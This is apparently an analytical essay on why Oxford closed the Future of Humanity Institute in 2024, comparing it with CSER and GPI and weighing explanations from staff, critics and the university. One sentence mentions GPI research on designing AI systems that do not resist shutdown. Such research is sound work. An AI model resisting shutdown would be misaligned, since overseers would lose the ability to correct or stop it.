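Forethought published 12 articles and podcast episodes between 17 October and 18 November 2026. Eight were directly about AI, on subjects such as military command, the race with China and how fast AI could improve itself. Two were about outer space, one was about philanthropy, and one was about how long humanity should spend on a "long reflection", a period of deliberation before it makes any irreversible choices about its future. Most think tanks cover a narrower range, and FHI's staff would have enjoyed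 much of this work, though AI also came up in several of the four pieces on other subjects.

Forethought's research also has a different motive from FHI's. At Littlegate House, a whiteboard might show a forecast of interstellar war, or Sandberg's thoughts on what music would be like if time had more than one dimension. Forethought seems to have less room for this. A contributor to the discussion of *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe* warned that Forethought "might not be ideal" for people who do their best work out of pure curiosity. It had recently taken on Stefan Torges to help turn its papers into action, partly by persuading AI companies to adopt safeguards.

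The closure did not cause all of this narrowing. AI governance was already FHI's largest team before it left in 2021, and nearly half of the 2020 summer fellows chose the subject. Had FHI survived, its researchers would have watched AI advance as quickly as everyone else did, and many of them would surely have dropped other work. Ord is free to choose his topics, and of the five most recent articles on his Forethought page, four are about trends in AI. (The fifth is about how to compare infinite quantities of value, so he has not given up the old interests altogether.)

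How much the loss matters depends on how good the research was. Cremer told Ough that "a good part of it was of low quality", and possibly harmful to people's understanding of global risk. Sandberg thinks the world needs more places like FHI. He points to the cafés of 1920s Vienna, Xerox PARC and classical Athens as places where clever people met, swapped ideas and produced breakthroughs, though he doesn't claim that FHI was in their class. His examples are all successes, and nobody remembers the cafés where clever people talked for years and produced nothing. But several of FHI's better papers, including the ones on collider safety and the unilateralist's curse, had authors from different fields who worked within a few doors of one another. They can still write together by email, but they are less likely to start a paper because one of them walked past another's whiteboard.

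The Mimir Center in Stockholm came closest to FHI's breadth. Institute for Futures Studies' *The Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research* page describes it as a project within that institute, though Ough calls it an independent research institute. Sandberg was one of its eight members besides its head. Its topics were the management of space, climate and other systemic weaknesses, social collapse, relations between humans and animals, decisions under great uncertainty, and personal identity and emulated minds. AI had no heading of its own. Effective Giving funded the project, which was due to run from 2023 to 2025. Its former head, Karim Jebari, now writes about it mostly in the past tense on Institute for Futures Studies' *Karim Jebari* page, but he is still working on one part of it, a board game to explain the research to policymakers.

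## Two comparisons: Cambridge's CSER and Oxford's GPI

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (GPI) studied much the same questions as FHI and had some of the same donors. GPI also belonged to the same faculty as FHI. Of the two, only CSER still exists.

CSER is still open. The *About* page of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which Cambridge launched in November 2023, lists CSER as one of the institute's three research centres. In May 2026 CSER's director was warning of a new nuclear arms race, according to the University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'*. GPI closed at the end of July 2025. Its closure announcement lists its publications and programmes but gives no reason. GPI outlasted FHI by 15 months, and CSER has so far outlasted FHI by more than two and a half years.

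FHI was open for 19 years and GPI for seven. CSER, which gives 2012 as its founding year, is 14 and will have to stay open until 2031 to match FHI. When FHI was 14, it had recently won the largest grant in the Faculty's history and had more staff than ever, and it would have looked like the safest of the three.

### How CSER began

In 2011 the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi to a conference dinner in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who later became a trustee of FHI's fundraising charity. Price asked what he did these days, and Tallinn said he spent much of his time trying to get people to worry about AI. *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden 2015) describes how Price, who held the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy at Cambridge, later introduced Tallinn to the astronomer Martin Rees, who already had a reputation for worrying about the end of the world. The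 three agreed to found a centre, and its website went up in June 2012.

For about three years, the centre had little more than a website and an advisory board of eminent people, including Stephen Hawking. Hebden wrote in April 2015 that it "isn't really there, at least not as a physical place". Price said the founders had picked the board members "to counter any perception of flakiness". FHI had relied on Oxford's name for the same purpose.

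The founders brought in Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in November 2012 to build the organisation. He had run FHI research programmes on emerging technologies and on modelling catastrophic risk, according to BBVA OpenMind's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*. He says he spent four years at FHI from 2011, so he must have worked for both institutes for a while. He has written that he took the Cambridge job somewhat reluctantly, with Bostrom's encouragement. He told Hebden it was a misconception that a university pays for a centre because well-known people have set it up.

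CSER's early method was to bring together experts who disagreed. In March 2015 it held a debate about experiments that had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, calculated that each laboratory doing such work for a year caused the equivalent of at least 2,000 deaths. Assuming a pandemic would kill a billion people, that corresponds to a one in 500,000 chance of causing one per laboratory per year. The 2,000 deaths are also twice the limit of 1,000 expected deaths that Ord and his colleagues had used for the particle collider. Derek Smith, who had co-written one of the bird flu studies, replied that without the research nobody would know whether to spend millions preparing for a natural pandemic. FHI's researchers would probably have modelled the problem and published the results themselves.

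Rees's influence made CSER's subject matter broader than FHI's from the start. CSER covered climate change and geoengineering as well as AI and engineered diseases. Its website says that workshops it co-organised at the Vatican contributed to the Pope's encyclical on climate change. The encyclical came out in June 2015, three months before CSER's first postdoctoral researchers started work, so the credit must belong to the centre's senior associates.

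### Grants that ran out

Tallinn provided the first money for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Its *CSER funding update new sponsors* names two further donors: Matt Wage, who worked in finance and belonged to an effective altruist organisation, and Victoria Elenowitz, who ran an investment fund in New York. They paid for workshops, publicity and the writing of grant applications. One of those applications, to the European Research Council, reached the final round but failed, although the council did fund FHI.

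CSER gained new funding in 2015, partly thanks to FHI, with which it shared the Musk-backed award for AI strategy. The Templeton World Charity Foundation also funded a three-year project under Price, described in the foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*. In a year CSER grew from one researcher to eight, including specialists in law, decision theory, biotechnology governance, population ethics and the culture of science.

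In an update to supporters, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2016) warned that its funding would end in September 2018 unless it won new grants. It was badly short of administrators, and most of its existing grants could not pay for them. Like FHI, CSER had temporary funding and too few staff to administer it.

CSER must have found more, because it was still hiring in 2019. Its *About us* gives an undated figure of 14 full-time staff, and by January 2025 it listed 18 names under that heading. Five were administrators, including one who managed the wider institute and another who split her time between it and CSER. CSER has apparently never been half as large as FHI was at its peak. Besides Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh, the 2016 update named seven researchers then at work, and only two of them, Shahar Avin and SJ Beard, were still on the staff list in 2025. CSER could replace those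 who left, as FHI could not after 2020.

CSER also helped create a larger centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which it spun off in 2016. The new centre studies AI and had £10 million for ten years. It was based in Cambridge, with branches at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley, and some of its money went to FHI. It advertised five Cambridge posts in its first year and could take on subjects that might otherwise have dominated CSER's work. Some people, including Jess Whittlestone, held positions at both centres. Since 2023 both have been part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with a third centre, for "human-inspired" AI.

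That arrangement gives CSER a host with a purpose similar to its own, whereas FHI answered to a board concerned mainly with philosophy. Stephen Cave directs the host, according to CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023). Four years before the launch, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in a journal article that the split between people worried about AI's near-term effects and those worried about its long-term effects was a mistake.

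### Changes of director

At least four people have run CSER. Ó hÉigeartaigh was its first executive director, and Catherine Rhodes, who had joined as a researcher, also held the post. Ó hÉigeartaigh later returned as interim director until July 2023, when the historian Matthew Connelly arrived from Columbia University. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* records a $1 million grant that had paid for a full five-year post for him.

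Connelly stayed for about a year and a half before Columbia offered him a job as vice dean. The best evidence that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was not very secure in late 2024 is its advertisement for his successor, *Director (Fixed term)*. The post was for one year, and whether it became permanent would depend on the success of a new master's degree in global risk and resilience. The duties included raising money and leading efforts "to secure longevity for the Centre within the University". It's a little odd that CSER offered a one-year contract less than two years into a five-year grant for a director, and neither CSER nor the donor seems to have explained this publicly.

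S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from Helsinki who works on nuclear war and had been a research affiliate of CSER, took over as director in March 2025. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's page *Professor S. M. Amadae* shows that she was still director in June 2026, so Cambridge must have extended the post, though perhaps not permanently.

The master's degree may matter more than any of these appointments. Students pay fees, and the university needs staff to teach those it has admitted. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, lists an assistant professor in global risk and resilience, the same name as the degree. FHI paid for doctoral students, but it had no degree of its own and its scholars did no teaching, so Oxford could close it without cancelling a course.

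### CSER and FHI side by side

| | FHI | CSER |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Faculty of Philosophy | Since 2023, an institute for technology and society; the School of Arts and Humanities helps with its hiring |
| Who could overrule the director | On research, nobody; on jobs, grants and contracts, the Faculty | On strategy, the founders and a board of professors; on jobs, the university |
| Succession | One director for 19 years | At least four in 14 years |
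| Funding | Academic grants at first, then mostly Open Philanthropy | Tallinn, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and others; few amounts public |
| Staff in the host's own discipline | A minority | The host has no single discipline |
| Publishing | Journal papers, a bestseller, technical reports, private documents | Journal papers, edited books, advice to governments |
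| Public controversies | Bostrom's email; the charge of eugenics; links with Bankman-Fried's circle | Little beyond disputes within the field |
| Administrative record | Missed procedures, battles with the Faculty, a hiring freeze | Short of administrators in 2016; no known freeze |

In 2019 CSER had a management board, chaired by the economist Partha Dasgupta, which received a report every six months. The version CSER published lists papers, workshops, visitors and meetings with officials in some detail. Regular reports like these keep senior people in the university informed about a centre's work. Bostrom seems to have had no such person to speak for him in the Faculty. By January 2025 CSER listed an advisory board of 15 people, with a secretary. Its members included Rees, Tallinn and Piers Millett, who had worked on biosecurity at FHI.

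The funding row makes CSER look more independent than it was. Tallinn co-founded the centre, supplied its seed money and still sits on its board. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which paid for Connelly. A quarrel with Tallinn might have hurt CSER about as much as one with Open Philanthropy would have hurt FHI.

CSER was partly lucky with controversy, since nobody found an email like Bostrom's in a founder's past. It also depended less on one person. When Oxford suspended Bostrom, his staff could get no decisions about the institute's future for seven months. When Connelly left Cambridge, CSER had a deputy director, Jessica Bland, and had already advertised his job. CSER also hosted some of the field's critics, including Luke Kemp and Torres, who was a visiting researcher for several months in 2019 and worked on papers with Beard.

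### One voice among many

The arrangements that made CSER steadier also limited Ó hÉigeartaigh, who built it. He wrote after FHI's closure that he had been too junior at Cambridge to play the part Bostrom played at Oxford. When he arrived, the centre already had a board of professors, most of whom had little involvement in the field and held different views from his. The founder who agreed with him most stayed out of running the centre, for reasons he thought were sound. Ó hÉigeartaigh's job was to carry out "a shared vision in which my influence was one of many".

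By 2015 he could see how far this might limit his own work, and he talked to Bostrom about resigning. Bostrom persuaded him that staying would do the most good. In hindsight he thinks someone who wanted to pursue their own vision should have carried on with academic work, become a professor and then started something smaller. He says Bostrom had "a pretty sweet setup at Oxford" because he had the power to do something unusual, and admits some frustration that it went wrong.

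These remarks come from an argument in which Ó hÉigeartaigh had blamed FHI for many of its troubles with the Faculty. A reader replied, as he summarised it, that his own centres had been bad for the world and so his opinion should not count. A milder complaint is that CSER gave up some original research for stability. This complaint has some merit. CSER has produced useful work, but it's hard to think of an idea from there that changed the field's vocabulary as much as the orthogonality thesis or the unilateralist's curse did. Many of its projects in 2016 were closer to existing disciplines, such as disaster law, climate indicators and biotechnology governance.

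Still, CSER took intellectual risks. Avin studied the case for awarding research grants by lottery, so that unusual ideas have a chance against safe ones. That work would have fitted in well at Littlegate House. "Democratising Risk", which a CSER researcher co-wrote, is probably the field's best-known attack on its own assumptions.

Ó hÉigeartaigh rejects the claim that his centres did harm. He admits that they differ from what he would have designed, "in some ways good no doubt, in some ways bad perhaps". He admires Bostrom for defending FHI's independence and doubts he would have had the courage to do the same. But he denies that an institute has to choose between original ideas and good relations with its university.

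His own experience supports him on this. His rank and a board with other interests constrained him at CSER, not paperwork. An institute could in principle have had both Bostrom's freedom and Cambridge's paperwork. It is also unclear whether the board caused the gap in originality. Bostrom had published two of the field's founding papers before FHI existed, and CSER would have needed to find someone similar, whoever supervised it.

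### GPI, in the same Faculty

GPI is the closer comparison. It shared FHI's Faculty, main donor and much of its outlook, and from 2021 the two shared a building. Its founding director was the philosopher Hilary Greaves, and it aimed to study unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good. GPI kept recruiting after FHI's freeze began. One online commenter claimed that it could recruit only because a charity, the Forethought Foundation, helped it get round the Faculty. The former FHI employee who has written most about the freeze replied that, as far as they knew, nearly all of GPI's staff worked for the university.

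GPI's staff were mostly philosophers and economists, with a few psychologists later on. A philosophy faculty knows how to judge philosophers, but GPI's second director, Eva Vivalt, was an economist, so Oxford could evidently give a senior post in this setting to someone from another discipline. Vivalt explains in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was on leave from the University of Toronto. This helped because Oxford did not have to offer her a long-term career.

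GPI also published the kind of work academics read. Its publications page lists six papers in *Noûs*, one of the most selective journals in philosophy, five of them by its own staff. Ord co-wrote one of the five, and Nick Beckstead, who had investigated FHI's grants for Open Philanthropy, co-wrote another. GPI ran 20 academic workshops and two series of memorial lectures, one named after Derek Parfit and the other after the economist Tony Atkinson. It also trained economists who had not yet started a doctorate, and reports 14 placements for them at universities such as Stanford, Chicago and MIT. A philosophy professor with no interest in existential risk could recognise that record as a success, but might not have known how to judge FHI's scholars, who could spend two years building software or advising a government.

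GPI and FHI worked on much of the same subject matter. Elliott Thornley worked at GPI on how to design an AI system that doesn't resist shutdown, a problem Stuart Armstrong had been writing about at FHI since 2010, and published a paper on it in *Philosophical Studies*. Toby Newberry, one of FHI's research scholars, wrote a technical report for GPI's series on how many lives the future might hold. GPI also employed people who thought FHI's conclusions were wrong. David Thorstad published articles there that challenged the astronomical value of reducing existential risk and the idea that AI might rapidly improve itself, and Teruji Thomas criticized the anthropic shadow argument. The Faculty probably found it easier to respect an institute whose researchers challenged their own side in journals.

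There is less evidence about GPI's relations with the Faculty. Former FHI staff said that GPI got on better with it than FHI did, and no account of a quarrel has come out. The institutes' closing statements are consistent with this. FHI complained of "increasing administrative headwinds", a phrase Ough quotes, while GPI did not thank or blame anyone.

GPI closed despite its good relations. Vivalt resigned after about two years, for personal reasons, and Adam Bales became acting director. She said at the time that money had become harder to raise, though she warned against gossip about this and pointed out that Open Philanthropy was not GPI's only funder. Open Philanthropy, its main donor, had recommended more money for GPI's running costs at some point after February 2023, so it was still supporting GPI then. GPI was also running its fellowship for doctoral students less often. Vivalt said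 this was because the fellowship took up so much of researchers' time and most of the benefit came from a few participants. FHI had much the same problem with its online summer fellowship.

Another reason she expected GPI to do less itself was that academics work wherever they can get permanent jobs, so most of the people interested in its questions would always be elsewhere. She thought GPI's main influence would come from supporting them, and she considered it a sign of success that other universities were now doing most of this research. If she was right, the case for a separate institute in Oxford was getting weaker. But she did not propose closing GPI, and it isn't known whether the decision to close it came from its staff, its donors or the university.

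### How much two cases can show

GPI's hiring narrows the possible reasons for the freeze. If the Faculty had objected to longtermism, to Open Philanthropy's money or to fixed-term research institutes in general, it would probably have stopped GPI from recruiting too.

The comparison can't show what the Faculty did object to, because the likely causes were all present at once. FHI was older and larger than GPI. It had more staff from outside philosophy, published less in philosophy journals, needed more unusual appointments and had a director who spent little time on the Faculty. Each of these could have led to another. For example, hiring biologists and engineers requires more exceptions to the rules, and each exception means more emails and another chance to annoy an administrator. Separating the causes would require an Oxford institute staffed mostly by engineers that filled in its forms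 on time, or one staffed mostly by philosophers that didn't, but neither seems to have existed.

CSER comes close to the first, since it had a mixed staff and no known quarrel with its hosts. But it was at another university, it had a board, and it was less than half FHI's size. It changed directors, and since 2023 it has belonged to an institute for interdisciplinary work. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran it for years, had made peace with the Faculty's head of administration when he was at FHI. CSER's record is consistent with his view that cooperation works, but Cambridge may also have been an easier host, or smaller centres may attract less attention.

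GPI, also a longtermist institute in the Faculty, recruited philosophers, published in the best journals and avoided any public quarrel, but it closed only 15 months after FHI. This makes it harder to argue that FHI would have survived by behaving more like GPI.

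## Competing explanations of the closure

People often conflate three questions about the closure: why FHI and the Faculty fell out, why nobody repaired the relationship, and why the university closed FHI in April 2024 when it could have let the remaining contracts run out. A good answer to one may not help answer the others.

Former staff, critics and the university have offered six main explanations. A quick way to test them is to check their timing, because whatever caused the freeze must have been present by late 2020.

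| Explanation | Who holds it | When the cause appeared | Early enough to explain the freeze? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Faculty suffocated FHI | Sandberg, Bostrom, Flynn | By 2011, and worse from 2018 | Yes |
| Bostrom mismanaged the relationship | Ó hÉigeartaigh, Cremer and, in part, Cotton-Barratt | By 2011 | Yes |
| FHI outgrew its host | Sandberg | About 2017 | Yes |
| Scandal | Mostly outsiders | November 2022 (FTX) and January 2023 (the email) | No |
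| The university lacked the capacity to manage FHI | The university, according to Bostrom | About 2018 | Yes |
| Philosophers thought little of FHI, or envied it | An Oxford academic and a former member of staff | Not known | Possibly |

Nobody seriously blames a shortage of money, since FHI had more than it could spend.

### "Oxford killed it"

Carrick Flynn, the administrator who dealt with the 308 emails, wrote after the closure that "FHI died because Oxford killed it". Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". This explanation doesn't require anyone to have intended the closure, because FHI's contracts were so short that a freeze alone could close it. If FHI had 40 staff on two-and-a-half-year contracts and could renew 30% of them, only 12 people would have been left by mid-2023, even without resignations or a scandal.

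Bostrom and the former staff whom Ough interviewed go further and think the Faculty meant to harm FHI. The evidence for this is weaker. The Faculty allowed some exceptions to the freeze and lent FHI an administrator when Singh left. Its chair was also due to change about a year before the Faculty decided not to renew the last contracts, so one person's hostility probably can't explain the whole period.

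Still, the Faculty did treat FHI differently from its neighbours. Slow procedures alone would have held up GPI too, but GPI went on recruiting. So either the Faculty disliked something about FHI in particular, or FHI had done something to justify the different treatment.

### Bostrom as a manager

Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks FHI gave the Faculty cause to act as it did. When someone online asked whether the trouble came from fear for Oxford's reputation, jealousy, a parasitic bureaucracy or "garden variety incompetence", he chose incompetence, meaning Bostrom's in dealing with the Faculty. He predicted that this would turn out to be the biggest single cause of the closure. He later said that he had copied the phrase from the question and would normally have put it more gently, but he stood by the claim.

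Ó hÉigeartaigh thought Oxford's administration was poor and had at times behaved very badly, but no worse than anyone should expect of a thousand-year-old institution with more than 10,000 employees. Bostrom knew what Oxford was like, chose to work there and benefited from its name, so in Ó hÉigeartaigh's view he should have learned to operate within its rules or taken FHI elsewhere.

Cremer's criticism was similar to Ough's. She said that Bostrom's autocratic leadership had overridden the signs that something was wrong at FHI, much as a brain can override the body's signals of stress. She thought his stubbornness might be desirable in a philosopher, but not in the head of an institute with difficult politics to manage. Ó hÉigeartaigh also saw both benefits and drawbacks in his stubbornness. He wrote in early 2023 that FHI could not have come into being without it, because academics are under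 constant pressure to do more conventional work and keep committees happy.

In an anonymous post from the same period, someone called on Bostrom to step down as director and stay on as a researcher. They alleged that he had lost five to ten administrators in a decade because he micromanaged them. Cotton-Barratt's complaint that he delegated badly is consistent with this. One former employee replied that they could think of nobody who considered Bostrom an asset as a manager. Another, who had been at FHI from 2018 to 2020, said they had never heard a colleague say he should step down.

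The post also said that the Faculty had imposed the freeze until FHI sorted out its administrative problems. This claim matters more than the complaints about Bostrom's style, because it would mean that the freeze was a way of forcing FHI to reform and that FHI could have ended it. But the post gave no evidence, and neither the Faculty nor FHI has published the terms of the freeze.

The best support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's explanation comes from "Where we failed", a short passage in Sandberg's final report. Sandberg was Bostrom's friend and blames the Faculty elsewhere in the report, which makes his admissions more credible. He concedes that FHI neglected university politics, misjudged how people would receive its messages and kept its informal structure for too long. He adds that an institute and its host need aligned incentives, and that both have to recognise this.

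His advice on how to start another FHI is slightly at odds with these admissions. He warns imitators not to ignore institutional politics, but he also lists FHI's inattention to "organizational politics" and "mainstream acceptance", and how seldom it held planning meetings, among the things that made it what it was. Some of what he regards as FHI's failure was evidently a policy that he still partly recommends.

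### The quarrel over Ó hÉigeartaigh's account

Ó hÉigeartaigh's fiercest critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the non-profit that proposed an "FHI of the West". Habryka argued that FHI had kept its independence longer than any similar institute he could think of, while the Cambridge centres Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped build had given in to pressure. He thought that a long conflict with a university forces anyone into visible mistakes, and that Bostrom's mistakes therefore did not show incompetence.

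Flynn answered Habryka before Ó hÉigeartaigh did. He had spent three and a half years at FHI, where he also had to manage its relations with the Faculty, which he compared to being caught between a belt grinder and a bigger belt grinder. He divided the blame differently from Ó hÉigeartaigh, but credited him with helping to keep FHI alive and thought his opinion deserved weight. In reply, Habryka suggested, with less confidence, that Oxford had bullied FHI and that FHI should have fought back harder, for example by threatening to leave or refusing to give way on certain points, even if that meant closing sooner.

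Ó hÉigeartaigh then wrote that people were treating intellectual independence, following the host university's procedures and getting on with its administrators as the same issue. He argued that FHI had to defend its independence, but that fighting over the other two had done it serious harm. This answer and private conversations with other former FHI staff made Habryka more sympathetic to the view that FHI's admirers were unfairly making the university out to be a villain. Ó hÉigeartaigh added that the needless fights had used up goodwill that FHI needed for more important matters.

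Ó hÉigeartaigh has the stronger argument. Bostrom was stubborn about fonts and expensive cups, but none of his ideas depended on them. Habryka's remedy also implies a criticism of Bostrom, who neither made peace with the Faculty nor left, although Habryka did not put it that way. Bostrom himself now wishes he had closed FHI in 2019 or 2020.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's monthly meetings worked when FHI was much smaller, so their success doesn't show that the same approach would have worked later. Flynn's 308 emails concerned a grant that the funder and the university had already approved, and nobody has suggested that FHI broke a rule.

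The two men also differed over FHI's overworked administrators. Flynn thanked them for sacrifices that he said had badly damaged their health, family lives and sometimes careers, though he did not want anyone else to make the same sacrifices. Ó hÉigeartaigh said this culture of heroism was one reason he had left. He thought FHI should have fixed whatever made people work absurd hours instead of praising them for it, and that it still could have done so while he was there.

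### A fish too big for its hole

In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg concludes that FHI closed because it "did not fit in with the surrounding administrative culture". He compares Oxford to a coral reef, built up haphazardly over centuries and full of holes where colourful fish can live. In this comparison, FHI was a fish that grew too big for its hole and had to either stay exposed to predators or enlarge the hole and upset the neighbours.

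An explanation more generous to both sides is that their hiring needs conflicted. A philosophy faculty mostly hires philosophers for the long term, while FHI wanted engineers and biologists quickly, for two years at a time. Every new FHI post therefore needed the Faculty to do something it was not set up to do. According to gossip after the closure, the trouble came largely from the growth of the AI governance team and the Research Scholars Programme, because the university disliked hiring so many junior people. Someone with knowledge of FHI warned that this was misleading, or at most a small part of the explanation.

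Growth explains why relations worsened around 2018, but not why they were bad in the first place. In 2011, when FHI had only a handful of researchers, its staff already blamed the Faculty's head of administration for everything. If size had been the whole problem, relations should also have recovered as FHI shrank, but the freeze was still in force in June 2022, when the institute was back to its 2017 headcount.

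Sandberg's image is also compatible with FHI having made mistakes. He writes that an organisation has to build relationships with its surroundings as it grows. FHI had about 40 staff by the end of the 2010s, but Bostrom still gave the Faculty hardly any of his time.

### Scandal

The freeze began about two years before FTX collapsed and the email appeared. One person, who said Oxford consulted them for a review of FHI's position before the email came out, recalled that relations were "already highly dysfunctional". So neither event can explain why the two sides fell out.

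A better version of this explanation is that Oxford's philosophers had long been uneasy about effective altruism. Some press coverage suggested that the movement's cult-like following had put them off, and Ough remarks that its uncompromising utilitarianism can annoy people. But the Faculty let GPI keep hiring, although GPI was at least as close to effective altruism as FHI was.

The email may have mattered more at the end, because it alienated people who might have spoken up for FHI. The Centre for Effective Altruism, its neighbour in Trajan House, condemned Bostrom's words. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was then running CSER and had spent part of 2022 trying to help FHI, said publicly that the apology had disappointed him. According to the anonymous post, Jonas Sandbrink, by then the biosecurity team's last full-time researcher, resigned and complained of Bostrom's "careless attitude" to social justice.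 Open Philanthropy had once appealed to the vice-chancellor on FHI's behalf but is not known to have done so again, and a second appeal would have been much harder to make while the institute's director was under investigation.

The university told Bostrom that the email had nothing to do with the closure. That may be true, but the university would have said so either way. It had just cleared him over the email, and saying that it was closing his institute because of it would have given him an obvious grievance.

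### Too little capacity

The university privately told Bostrom that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. This sounds like an excuse, but it has some merit. The Faculty's research centres had grown to employ more people than its core of permanent philosophers, and all their contracts, grants and visas needed processing. If the Faculty could not keep up, it might well have stopped new work from its most demanding centre first.

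The Institute for Ethics in AI opened in September 2020, a few months at most before the freeze, and may have used up the Faculty's remaining capacity. But the Faculty chose to take it on, so it apparently preferred to use its limited capacity there. The same is true of the lab it announced in August 2024.

The Faculty's capacity to manage FHI also depended on how FHI behaved, since an institute of the same size that followed the Faculty's procedures would have needed less managing. Another factor was whether the Faculty was willing to employ and supervise the extra administrators that FHI could have paid for.

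### Low regard, or envy

An academic from another department told Ough that Oxford's philosophers had a low opinion of FHI. A former FHI staff member wondered whether the philosophers resented it, since academic status is often zero-sum and FHI was getting so much attention. These explanations are nearly opposite, but both could be true, because people may resent a colleague's success more when they think the work is poor.

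One commentator who sympathised with Oxford's decision thought that FHI had blurred the line between research and activism. The commentator cited a proposal for a national institute for biological security, which they agreed with but did not think belonged in a university. Another reader replied, persuasively, that social scientists routinely publish policy recommendations, often far more controversial ones. The Faculty had submitted *Superintelligence* to the national assessment as an example of research that changed policy, so it can't have objected to policy influence in itself.

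Other readers argued about why FHI had needed to manage the relationship if it was bringing Oxford money and prestige. One replied that FHI's prestige came from Oxford, and another that FHI had relied on Oxford's prestige early on but later gave Oxford more than it had received. But the benefits did not necessarily reach the people whose cooperation FHI needed. The university got the publicity, while FHI's grants mostly paid for its own researchers and students. A philosopher in the Faculty who wanted better colleagues in ancient philosophy gained very little from either. As one reader pointed out, the list of papers that FHI's admirers were proud of would also look short to an ordinary philosophy department after nearly two decades. Ough calls GPI "less zany than FHI and more academically legible", and GPI's papers in leading philosophy journals support this.

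The Faculty's low regard for FHI doesn't explain the freeze well by itself, because the Faculty had tolerated FHI for 15 years. Envy would fit the timing better, since FHI won its record grant in 2018, but nobody has produced direct evidence of it. Low regard more plausibly meant that few philosophers in the Faculty saw a reason to defend FHI when it got into trouble.

### Why nobody repaired it

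The main cause of the breakdown was probably a real mismatch between FHI and its host, which Bostrom made worse by neglecting the Faculty and picking needless fights, and which grew from a nuisance into a serious burden as FHI expanded. This account fits the early friction, the success of the monthly meetings and the decline after 2018. It also fits the contrast with GPI, though GPI's staff and publications would have made it easier to host in any case.

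Once the freeze was in place, FHI's appeal to the vice-chancellor and the leak of Cotton-Barratt's letter made a settlement less likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh compared the later years to a failing marriage in which each side puts the worst interpretation on everything the other does. In early 2023 he suggested appointing a co-director alongside Bostrom, which might have given the Faculty someone it could deal with, but by then the university had suspended Bostrom and would not discuss the institute's future with anyone else.

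Bostrom's failings can explain why the Faculty lost patience, but the Faculty also had a duty to its employees. It restricted their institute for more than three years, and nobody has said on the record that it told FHI what would end the freeze. Junior researchers who had never bought a SIM card or skipped a risk assessment lost the chance of another contract. If the Faculty's real objection was to Bostrom, it could have made a new director a condition of lifting the freeze, and it may have done so privately.

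### Why April 2024

In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew any contracts, so FHI would have disappeared even if no one had taken further action. Closing it on a fixed date also took away its name, its office and any chance that a friendlier department or a new director might revive it.

The university's appeal to limited capacity is more convincing as an explanation of the closure than of the freeze. Even a tiny institute needs somebody to manage its accounts, computers and rooms, and the Faculty was already lending FHI an administrator. FHI also had unspent grant money, which may have been easier to deal with once the institute had an end date. The investigation may explain the timing of the decision. While it lasted, the university could hardly settle the institute's future without seeming to prejudge the result. After Bostrom returned in August 2023, the Faculty had to choose between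 rebuilding FHI under him and closing it, and within a few months it chose closure.

Oxford kept some of FHI's people and still had researchers working on its subjects. Ord, for example, continued to study much the same questions at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. That suggests the university wanted to end the institute and the trouble that came with it more than it wanted to end the research.

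Ord told his colleagues at the wake that FHI's closure had been "over-determined", meaning that several causes were each enough to bring it about. That was true by early 2023, but not in 2020. The freeze would have emptied the institute within a few years even without the email, and an institute that could not replace anyone was too weak to survive seven months without a director. If FHI had still been able to hire, it might have carried on under someone else after losing Bostrom, as CSER did when Connelly left.
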